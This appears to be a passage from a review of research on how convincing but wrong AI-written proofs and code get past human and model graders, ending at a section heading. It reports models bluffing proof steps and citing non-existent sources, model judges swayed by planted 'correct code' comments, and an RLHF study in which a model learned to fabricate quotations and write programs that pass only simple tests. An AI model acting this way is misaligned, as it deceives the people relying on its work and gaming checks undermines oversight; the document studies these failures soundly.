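In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had 11 models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), four times each. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. Four experts graded the proofs, all of whom had been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) team or in the final selection for it. Two experts independently marked each problem out of seven points.

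The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6 out of 42. Three others scored between 8 and 10.3, and the remaining seven scored 2 or less. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. The experts found many bluffed steps. For example, o3-mini frequently called essential steps "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave non-existent citations. Models also asserted without proof that patterns found in small cases always held.

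The researchers then gave three models the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading, and asked them to mark the same proofs. Averaging the published totals over the four models that did best with the experts and over the other seven gives:

| Grader | Four best models (of 42) | Other seven models (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
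| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 |

Claude 3.7 and o3-mini scored the proofs far too high, and o3-mini also barely distinguished the better group from the worse one. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, about 22 times the experts' 0.9. o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts' but biased towards answers from OpenAI's models.

Presentation may explain some of the scores o3-mini gave. o3-mini gave QwQ's solutions 23.8 points and Flash-Thinking's 10.5, although the experts gave each less than 2. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler attempts were easier for the grader to interpret, while Flash-Thinking often put several attempts into one answer. They did not test this by rewriting any solutions.

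These scores were soon outdated. According to *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025), Google and OpenAI announced later that year that their systems had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and an independent group reported the same result using Gemini 2.5 Pro in a multi-step procedure.

### Grading with and without reference material

To find out what a model needs to grade proofs well, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues collected 435 proofs of 145 competition problems for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7 using marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted from correct solutions, but they could give credit for valid alternative approaches. Two experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point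 of each other in 87.5% of those cases.

The researchers called this collection ProofBench and used it to test model graders, with and without a correct solution and the marking scheme:

| Grader | Average over-scoring, without | with | Average size of error, without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 0.63 | 2.11 | 1.34 |
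| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 0.73 | 2.84 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 2.20 |

Every grader was too generous without the reference material and became more accurate with it. Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme.

Ma and colleagues then compared o3's scores with and without the material. Without it, o3 over-scored weak proofs, worth 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points on average. It gave strong proofs, worth 5 to 7, 0.8 points less than it did with the material. Removing the material therefore made o3 worse at separating weak proofs from strong ones, rather than just raising its scores overall.

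The researchers inspected the 20 cases where scores from the two versions of the grader differed most, by four points or more. In 80% of them, the proof had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. One was o3's proof of a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for university students. Without the reference material, the grader labeled it "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the material, the grader identified that a key inequality fails for some values and gave it 1 point.

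The 80% figure is weaker evidence about presentation than it seems. Nearly all proofs by these models may look sophisticated, and the researchers do not report how many did among those on which the two versions of the grader agreed. The disagreements were also between these two versions, so the figure doesn't measure how often the grader disagreed with experts.

Another result suggests why the grader might fall back on presentation. When o3 had scored at most 2 points in its own attempt at a problem, it over-scored proofs of that problem by 1.4 points if it had no reference material. On problems it could solve, it was 0.9 points stricter without the material than with it. A grader that can't solve a problem probably can't tell how much progress a proof has made, so it may rely mostly on whether the proof has the layout and vocabulary of a finished one. Separating the effect of polish from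 that of difficulty would require grading the same wrong proof in plainer and more polished styles.

Even with the full reference material, the study's best grader, ProofGrader, which takes the median of five runs of o3, gave 10.8% of proofs more than one point too much and 12.2% more than one point too little. The proofs it graded too generously often had sections and lemmas that matched the marking scheme, but their central claim was false. In one case, Gemini built an elaborate argument about the heights of paths but never made the required check that the paths don't cross.

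The experts' grades may also be closer to the models' grades than fully independent grades would have been, because the experts could consult an AI-generated judgement and used the same marking schemes as the model graders. When o3 used a newly generated scheme instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to about 1.2 points.

### Planted errors and keyword matching

The proofs in ProofBench contain whatever mistakes the models made, so it's hard to say which kinds of error a grader misses. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They picked a target grade for each new version and introduced errors that should lower its score to that grade under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions, which they called Trojan-Bench(H).

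Their list of planted errors has 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Six more entries are marked "None", so a few of the solutions may have no planted error. Many of the errors are bluffed steps, like the one in the proof about 341, surrounded by text that a competent mathematician wrote.

Two people graded every solution independently. They gave the same grade in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. The researchers measure agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered grades:

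κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here O is how often one grader gave i points and the other gave j, and E is how often this would happen by chance. Because the difference is squared, a disagreement of six points counts 36 times as much as a disagreement of one. The two human graders reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the reference material, and none exceeded 0.53 without it.

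Most models did better with the material, but three that the researchers call small did worse on correlation, which measures whether a grader gives better proofs higher scores, regardless of how generous it is overall. The table shows these three models and two stronger graders.

| Grader | Average over-scoring, without | with | Correlation with human grades, without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
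| Qwen3-8B | 1.04 | 2.91 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.14 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −1.00 | 1.94 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | −0.60 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −1.41 | −0.62 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The marking scheme mainly made the three "small" graders more generous. In signal detection terms, it lowered their threshold for awarding points without clearly harming discrimination, since their ability to rank the proofs hardly changed and GPT-5 Mini's improved slightly. The two stronger graders also gave more points, but they became noticeably better at ranking the proofs.

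Ospanov and colleagues attribute the generosity to keyword matching. A marking scheme lists the parts of a correct proof, such as defining a graph, applying Hall's theorem (a result about matching people to items) and reducing the problem to a smaller case. A wrong proof can mention all of these in the right order. In one case, GPT-5 Mini gave no point for the graph because its definition was wrong, but gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem to that graph, even though it wrote that this step depended on the faulty definition. The human grade was 0, while GPT-5 Mini's average over 16 attempts was 5.62 with the marking scheme and 0.75 without it.

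Kimi-K2.5 gave another wrong solution to this problem full marks every time it graded with the scheme, and an average of 0.69 without it. These examples show how a grader can go wrong, but not how often, because the researchers picked the cases with the largest differences.

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings did not help much, because Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with each other on 38 of the 48 solutions and mostly repeated the same mistakes. The researchers therefore developed MABGrader, a method in which the model argues for each of the eight possible grades and then judges how strong each argument is. MABGrader cut Gemini 3 Pro's average over-scoring from 1.38 to 0.34 points and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. Part of the gain may come from strictness, because the method picks the lowest grade when several arguments tie. It also slightly under-scored some of the better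 proofs.

### Why the same material helped and hurt

GPT-4o took part in both studies. Reference material reduced its average error from 3.0 to 2.2 points on ProofBench but increased it from 2.1 to 3.1 on the planted errors. The conflict between the studies is therefore not fully explained by strong graders being able to use a marking scheme and weak ones being unable to.

How well a grader performs probably depends as much on the proofs as on the grader. On ProofBench, a model that failed to solve a problem often wrote something quite unlike the correct solution, so a poor match with the reference was a useful sign of a poor proof. The solutions with planted errors were altered copies of the reference and resembled it whether or not they were correct, so resemblance was almost useless as a sign of correctness. A grader that relies on resemblance will therefore do well on the ProofBench proofs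 and badly on the altered copies, even if it grades both in the same way.

This explanation is untested, and the studies also used different prompts. A direct test would give the same grader two equally wrong proofs of the same problem, one close to the reference solution and one far from it.

### Detecting a wrong proof and scoring it

A grader can be too generous and still reject most wrong proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 90 of its own proofs of difficult problems proposed for the IMO, and 385 proofs by various models from the 2025 IMO and USAMO. The model had no reference solutions at this stage. The researchers conclude that models can reliably flag incorrect proofs, including subtly incorrect ones, but struggle to assign partial credit.

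The grader gave too many points mainly to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4. A proof worth 1 point might get 3, which is too high but not a false acceptance if a proof needs at least 5 to count as correct. On the IMO and USAMO proofs, Gemini's average error was 2.3 points. Giving every proof the same middling score would have reduced the average error to 1.9. Gemini's grades still correlated with the human grades at 0.67, because it usually ranked better proofs higher.

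Adding 1.7 points to a proof worth 1 still leaves it well short of a pass, which partly reconciles the finding with the over-scoring on ProofBench. But the conclusion about reliable flagging depends on which side of a cut-off the grades fall, and the researchers don't report a separate false acceptance rate for that cut-off. The Putnam proof that went from 1 point to 7 would count as a false acceptance under any reasonable cut-off.

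Mahdavi and colleagues also built a procedure that finds the known solution most similar to the proof, breaks that solution into its main ideas, and derives a marking scheme from them. The procedure brought the grades closer to human ones. Like ProofGrader, it requires that someone has already solved the problem.

### Research mathematics

Research proofs usually have no reference solution to compare them with, and the model graders on ProofBench were most generous when they lacked one. Human experts must also grade these proofs without a reference solution or a list of the steps required. They may know the field well, but a new proof can combine methods that few people know equally well.

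First Proof, which mathematicians launched in February 2026, takes its questions from research rather than competitions. A second batch, with formal grading, followed in June 2026. Experts at first found some of the claimed solutions credible but later rejected them.

Such reversals show that experts can accept a wrong proof on first reading. They don't give a false acceptance rate, because that also requires knowing how many wrong proofs the experts rejected immediately. They also don't show that presentation was responsible, since experts can miss a subtle error in a badly written proof too. They do suggest that an early expert opinion is a poor reference label, and that a study should record how long the experts spent and whether they checked every step.

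A check of eleven OpenAI preprints also found errors, although the main conclusions survived. The account comes from an author close to the checking tool, so an independent assessment of the errors and their seriousness would be better. The surviving conclusions are reassuring for anyone who wants to use the results, but they don't show that the original proofs were sound, just as 13 being prime doesn't fix a faulty argument that it is. Counting errors doesn't distinguish those an expert can repair in a line from those that require a new idea.

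### The loss of warning signs

Mathematicians rarely check every line of a paper with equal care. They look for signs of trouble, such as a misused technical term, awkward notation or a vague passage where the main difficulty should be, and slow down there. One view is that AI proofs are harder to check because they lack these signs. A model can write the hard parts as fluently as the easy ones, and can use specialist terms correctly in false statements.

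The competition studies give this view some support. Petrov and colleagues note that human contestants typically have a clear sense of whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models claimed success almost every time. A person who knows that a step is missing may say so or write more hesitantly at that point. Ma and colleagues explicitly told the models that it was better to state their uncertainty than to make incorrect claims, but the models still produced confident proofs that rested on false statements.

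A mathematician who still treats fluent, correct terminology as a sign of understanding will check the wrong parts of a proof. But graders still have reason to look more closely when they can't find a cited theorem anywhere or see the word "trivial" beside an essential step.

None of these four grading studies compared how often experts miss errors in human and AI proofs. A fair comparison would put the same error into proofs in both styles, hide who wrote them, and record how many experts find it and how long they take. Until someone does this, the lost warning signs are a plausible explanation for why AI proofs are hard to check, but their effect on how often experts accept incorrect proofs is unmeasured.

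### What formal checking settles

A *proof assistant* such as Lean removes the need to judge a proof by how it reads. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. This catches all three kinds of bluff. The program does not accept a claim just because the author calls it obvious, it checks calculations exactly, and it allows a theorem to be used only when its conditions are met. For example, it would reject an attempt to prove that 341 is prime using Fermat's little theorem, because the theorem assumes the number is prime.

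A successful formal check shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, but not that the statement means what the author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will believe something false. Someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, although this usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

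A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. The two may take different routes, and the written version can contain a bluffed step that the formal one avoids. If only one lemma has a formal proof, the rest of the argument is as uncertain as before. A note that a paper has been "verified in Lean" can then be a surface feature itself, because it impresses readers who don't check what was verified.

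A failed check is harder to interpret. According to Petrov and colleagues, a minor error can cause the rejection of an otherwise valid proof. Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation from ordinary language into a formal one as brittle and extremely difficult, so a correct proof may fail because of a translation error. An expert therefore has to find out whether the gap is in the argument or only in its formal version.

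## Code review and program comprehension studies

Running a program is one way to check it, but each run covers only one input, so someone usually reads the code as well. In *code review*, a second programmer reads a proposed change before the team adopts it. The way the code is written can mislead this reader. Clean code can look so competent that the reader trusts it, and tangled code can be so hard to follow that the reader doesn't really check it.

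### One bug in two styles

Suppose a programmer needs a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. If the list has an even number of entries, the median is the average of the two in the middle, so the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. Both of these Python functions return 3 instead:

```python
def median(numbers):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
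    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

```python
def f(a):
    b = list(a)
    for i in range(len(a) // 2 + 1):
        s = 0
        for j in range(len(b)):
            if b[j] < b[s]:
                s = j
        r = b.pop(s)
    return r
```

The first function sorts the list and returns the middle entry. The second repeatedly removes the smallest remaining entry until it reaches that same middle entry. Neither averages the two middle entries when the list has an even number of entries. Both pass a simple test that checks that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2.

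In the first version, the name, the description and the three short lines match, and a reader will notice the bug only if they think of a list with an even number of entries. In the second, a reader first has to work out what `s` and `r` stand for. Someone in a hurry may skip this and rely on the test.

*Cyclomatic complexity* is a common measure of how tangled code is. It counts the independent paths through a program, meaning the smallest set of routes from which one can piece together all the others. If a function has N steps and E possible moves from one step to another, then

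complexity = E − N + 2

A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of moves between its steps, minus the number of steps, plus two. For most code, this equals the number of loops and conditions plus one. A function with three steps in a row has two moves between them, so its complexity is 1. A function with eight steps and ten moves has a complexity of 4, which matches its two loops and one condition.

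Correcting the first function would add a condition for even lists and raise its complexity to 2. The buggy version is simpler because it leaves out a case, so low complexity doesn't guarantee correctness.

### What complexity predicts

Evidence is mixed on whether complexity predicts how well people understand code, as it should if complexity makes bugs harder to find. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, describe an experiment in which Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether 121 measures, including cyclomatic complexity, the number of lines and the developers' experience, correlated with how well professional developers understood pieces of code. None correlated significantly, even after the researchers repeated the study with a larger sample. Trockman and colleagues later reanalysed the data with different statistical methods and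 found a small but significant correlation between features of the code and understanding.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues then combined data from ten studies, with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code. They tested a newer measure, *cognitive complexity*, which gives extra weight to nesting. A loop counts 1, a loop inside it counts 2 and a condition inside both counts 3, so the tangled median function scores 6 and the clean one 0. This measure did correlate with how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they rated it. But results were mixed for whether people answered questions about the code correctly, the closest of these outcomes to finding a bug.

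Code complexity seems to predict how much effort readers spend better than it predicts their mistakes. Experiments may understate how much complexity contributes to mistakes in everyday work, because participants have to answer questions about the code, while a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a study plan that has no results yet, notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

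Wen and colleagues report that programs became less readable after RLHF. However, *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found AI-written code about as readable overall as human-written code, though with different kinds of problems. For most AI-written code, misplaced trust in a clean appearance may therefore be a greater risk than poor readability.

### What reviewers look at

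Finding bugs is only a small part of code review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Beller and colleagues that only about 15% of the changes that came out of reviews affected what the program does. Most of the others improved its structure or documentation. These figures suggest that a thorough-looking review may have dealt mostly with style, though they don't show how many bugs reviewers missed.

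Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. This suggests that looking longer helps, although good reviewers may simply linger once they suspect a problem. In another eye-tracking study, people looked less at code with less nesting, but total review time was the same whether or not the code was logically correct, so the errors evidently did not slow readers down.

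Khojah and colleagues had 32 practitioners review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The labels also included highlighting and the supposed prompt, so some of the extra attention may not have come from distrust. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time led participants to find more bugs.

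The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. At that pace, a 1,000-line change would take more than two hours to review, though a model can write one in minutes. Reviewers therefore probably spend less time per line on large changes, but none of these experiments varied the size of a change to measure how many more bugs reviewers would miss. Help from a model doesn't necessarily direct reviewers' attention to serious bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received model-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones.

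### Wrong answers and insecure code from early assistants

The best-known studies of how programmers judge AI output used models that are now several generations old. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. In the code examples, 98% of the syntax was valid, but many examples contained faulty logic or used a software library wrongly. Valid syntax was therefore almost useless as a sign that an answer was right.

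Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and rated both. They failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers, even though every participant copied or tested code from at least one answer. When asked what had misled them, seven mentioned logical, insightful explanations and comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. People don't always know what influenced them, and the researchers did not rewrite any answers to test whether these qualities caused the participants' errors.

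Participants preferred the ChatGPT answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% figure is not by itself evidence that errors made answers more appealing, because if most of the ChatGPT answers in the sample were wrong, most of the preferred ones would be wrong too.

In Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, participants wrote code themselves instead of judging finished answers. The researchers gave 33 people access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, while 14 others worked without it. Both groups could search the internet. The table shows the share of solutions with no security mistakes:

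| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The group without the assistant was so small that each person accounted for 7 percentage points. When the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is therefore only suggestive, and it applies to Codex, not to current models.

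On every task, participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. In the file task, participants with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, against 1.5 for those with secure ones. Trust may have led participants to check less, but they gave these ratings afterwards, and those who knew more about security may have both trusted the assistant less and written safer code.

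### Judging AI-written assertions

One proposal for making AI-written code easier to review is to have people read *assertions*, which are short statements about what the code should do. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error when a condition does not hold, for example when a list is out of order. Reading a few assertions takes less time than reading a whole program, but it helps only if people can tell which ones are right.

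In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, read short functions and judged whether an assertion about each function's result was correct. They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones. These rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3, so participants were poor at telling the two apart and inclined to accept. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether their verdict was right or wrong.

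Participants did worst on an assertion about a function that returns the entries two lists share, without duplicates. The assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained a shared entry twice, and only 10% of participants recognised it as wrong. For a function about matching brackets, 82% spotted the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. With just 26 functions, the averages depend a lot on which ones the researchers chose. They also selected functions with one correct and one wrong assertion, so wrong assertions were far more common than in ordinary use.

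Participants took 123 seconds on average to identify a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud during the task, and they often compared parts of the assertion with the function's description to check that they matched. This resembles the keyword matching that Ospanov and colleagues found in models grading proofs. It would miss the bug in the clean median function, because that code matches its description almost phrase by phrase.

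Adding a plain-English comment did not improve accuracy, even when the comment was exact. Accuracy was lowest when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions. Participants judged 54.3% of these assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% of those without a comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only relative to exact comments, and this was one of several comparisons. The wrong assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this didn't explain why participants missed them.

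GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these assertions, and people wrote the code in the eye-tracking study, so neither 2026 experiment measured how many bugs reviewers miss in code from current models. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that when they were still uncertain about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI had written it than if a person had. That would lower false acceptance if they did it in practice, but the survey collected only self-reports.

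### Model judges of code

Developers also use models to judge code, especially when they have no tests to run. Earlier models were not very accurate judges even when nobody tried to mislead them. Cihan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 492 pieces of AI-written code with descriptions of the problems. GPT-4o classified 68.5% correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 63.9% correctly.

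Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, changed the appearance of programs without changing what they do. They took human solutions to programming contest problems, 200 correct and 200 wrong in each of five languages, and removed all the comments. They then made one change at a time. The table shows how often two of their six judges accepted the Python programs:

| Change | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong |
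|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
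| One unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

The comment "correct code" made both judges accept more correct and incorrect programs. For GPT-4o, the response criterion (c) fell from about −0.34 to −0.70, while discrimination (d') stayed at about 1.4. As with polish, d' would fall if only the incorrect programs had the comment, in this case to about 1.05. Comments that describe the wrong task had the largest effect on GPT-4o, but a strict judge could reasonably count a false comment as a flaw, even in a working program.

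The effect of the random names is harder to justify, because they remove information that helps a reader. Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged programs more leniently when the names had two or more random letters, and increasingly so as the names grew longer. They suggest the judge may take long names as a sign of sophistication. People would probably find such code harder to read, so the names may mislead models but not people, though nobody gave the programs to human reviewers.

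Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, but adding more made Gemini more lenient. Eight unused functions made the programs more than five times as long, and Gemini then accepted 53% of the wrong programs instead of 37%, as well as more of the correct ones. The added length, the apparent sophistication or both could explain this.

Who wrote the code may also influence LLM judges. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), all the judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code but tended to overrate code from models. Some judges rejected correct programs because they misunderstood a statement in the code.

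In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had three language models judge which of two pieces of code was better. They left the code unchanged but added cues about things such as authority or length to the judges' instructions. Accuracy tended to rise when a cue favoured the better code and to fall sharply when it favoured the worse. Two of the judges were small open models, but the third, a GPT model, was also affected. When it chose between sets of tests, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% after the researchers added distracting material.

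### How far tests reach

Running a program partly avoids these problems, since comments and variable names don't affect what it returns. But a test reveals a bug only if its input triggers the bug. The test with 3, 1 and 2 runs every line and takes every branch of both median functions, so its *test coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, is 100%. It still misses the bug because the fault is that some necessary code is missing.

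More tests help, but rare bugs can survive many of them. If a bug affects a share p of inputs and someone runs n tests on random inputs, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bug affects 1% of inputs, there is about a 71% chance that 34 randomly chosen tests, the average number in the study by Wen and colleagues, will all miss it. A good tester does better by deliberately choosing unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a list with an even number of entries. A tester who shares the programmer's misunderstanding may do worse. Someone who thinks the median is always the middle entry might even write a test that requires the answer 3, instead of 2.5, for the list 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each.

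Two participants in the experiment by Perry and colleagues tested their code and still submitted faulty solutions. One tested only whether a message-signing function produced working signatures, so the insecure code passed. The other tested a number-formatting function but did not find that the program reserved too little memory for its result and could not handle some large numbers.

Asking a model judge to write tests does not stop misleading comments from swaying it. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before giving its verdict, apparently without running them. Its average accuracy on unaltered Python programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and the comment "correct code" still raised its acceptance of wrong programs from 30% to 37%. A judge that writes tests without running them can still misread the program.

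Passing tests can also become a surface feature. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when the change was labeled as machine-generated. This shift is sensible if reviewers check which inputs the tests cover, but not if they only check that all the tests passed.

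## A training experiment on convincing wrong answers and the dispute over it

A model rewarded for passing a reviewer's tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues studied this risk in programs and in answers about long texts, using people to judge the results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the training. Wen and colleagues defend their design, so it takes some care to work out which findings hold up.

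### Three rewards

The experiment distinguishes what developers want (true correctness) from what they can collect (human verdicts) and from what the model actually learns to raise (the training signal):

| | Questions about a passage | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The chosen option matches the reference label | The program passes every test |
| Human verdict | An evaluator decides within 3 minutes | An evaluator decides within 10 minutes |
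| Training signal | A reward model's score | The program passes the two simplest tests |

The training signal stands in for human verdicts because asking people to judge every output would cost too much. Wen and colleagues hypothesised that a model exploiting weaknesses in the signal will also convince people of wrong answers. This doesn't necessarily follow, since an earlier model trained to raise an automatic score for summaries wrote barely readable text that would have fooled nobody.

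Each question was about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained it separately with each of two reward models. The "task-specific" one had learned from people's judgements of arguments in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, and the "general" one from votes on Chatbot Arena.

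The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

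### What the evaluators accepted

The 35 people who judged the answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and could read the full passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and could run them on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who were careless or inaccurate in practice rounds, including some who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably harder to mislead than typical ones. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

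Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

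The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Each setting had about 100 of these questions, which gives each rise a standard error of roughly 7 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points.

On the questions, evaluators also seem to have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept both. With the general reward model, about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, so the 48.2% error rate after training means that evaluators accepted correct answers only about 4 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from about 18 before. With the task-specific reward model, their judgments after training were less accurate than random guessing.

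Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had put less effort into judging the trained model's output. On questions, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The average increase was statistically significant in every setting, though only just for programs (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

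In another control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the output for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect signals. The arguments for answers to the reading questions were generally unconvincing, because the training didn't reward good arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This control suggests that the effect came from the imperfect signals and not from reinforcement learning itself. It doesn't show whether those signals were realistic, which is what the dispute is about.

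### How the answers changed

The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before training the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. An evaluator who had the real passage wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model also cherry-picked genuine passages, as in the one-sided answers described earlier, though it could mix them with false claims. In one case, it wrongly answered that some characters in a story were aliens and quoted parts of the story that seemed to support this. The evaluator thought it had provided the evidence needed.

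The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes started out arguing for one option and ended up defending the other, and evaluators noticed. People in the experiment by Si and colleagues had also used this kind of inconsistency to reject wrong explanations.

Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the initial model typically failed the first test. On one problem, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the initial model's program failed the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's incorrect programs also had more tangled control flow, fewer helper functions, and fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

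Most of these observations come from individual cases, and the researchers did not vary one feature at a time, so we can't tell which changes misled people. In the programming task, much of the effect may have little to do with presentation. The trained model had learned to write programs that pass simple tests, and passing such a test is real but weak evidence that a program works.

### Faults in the training

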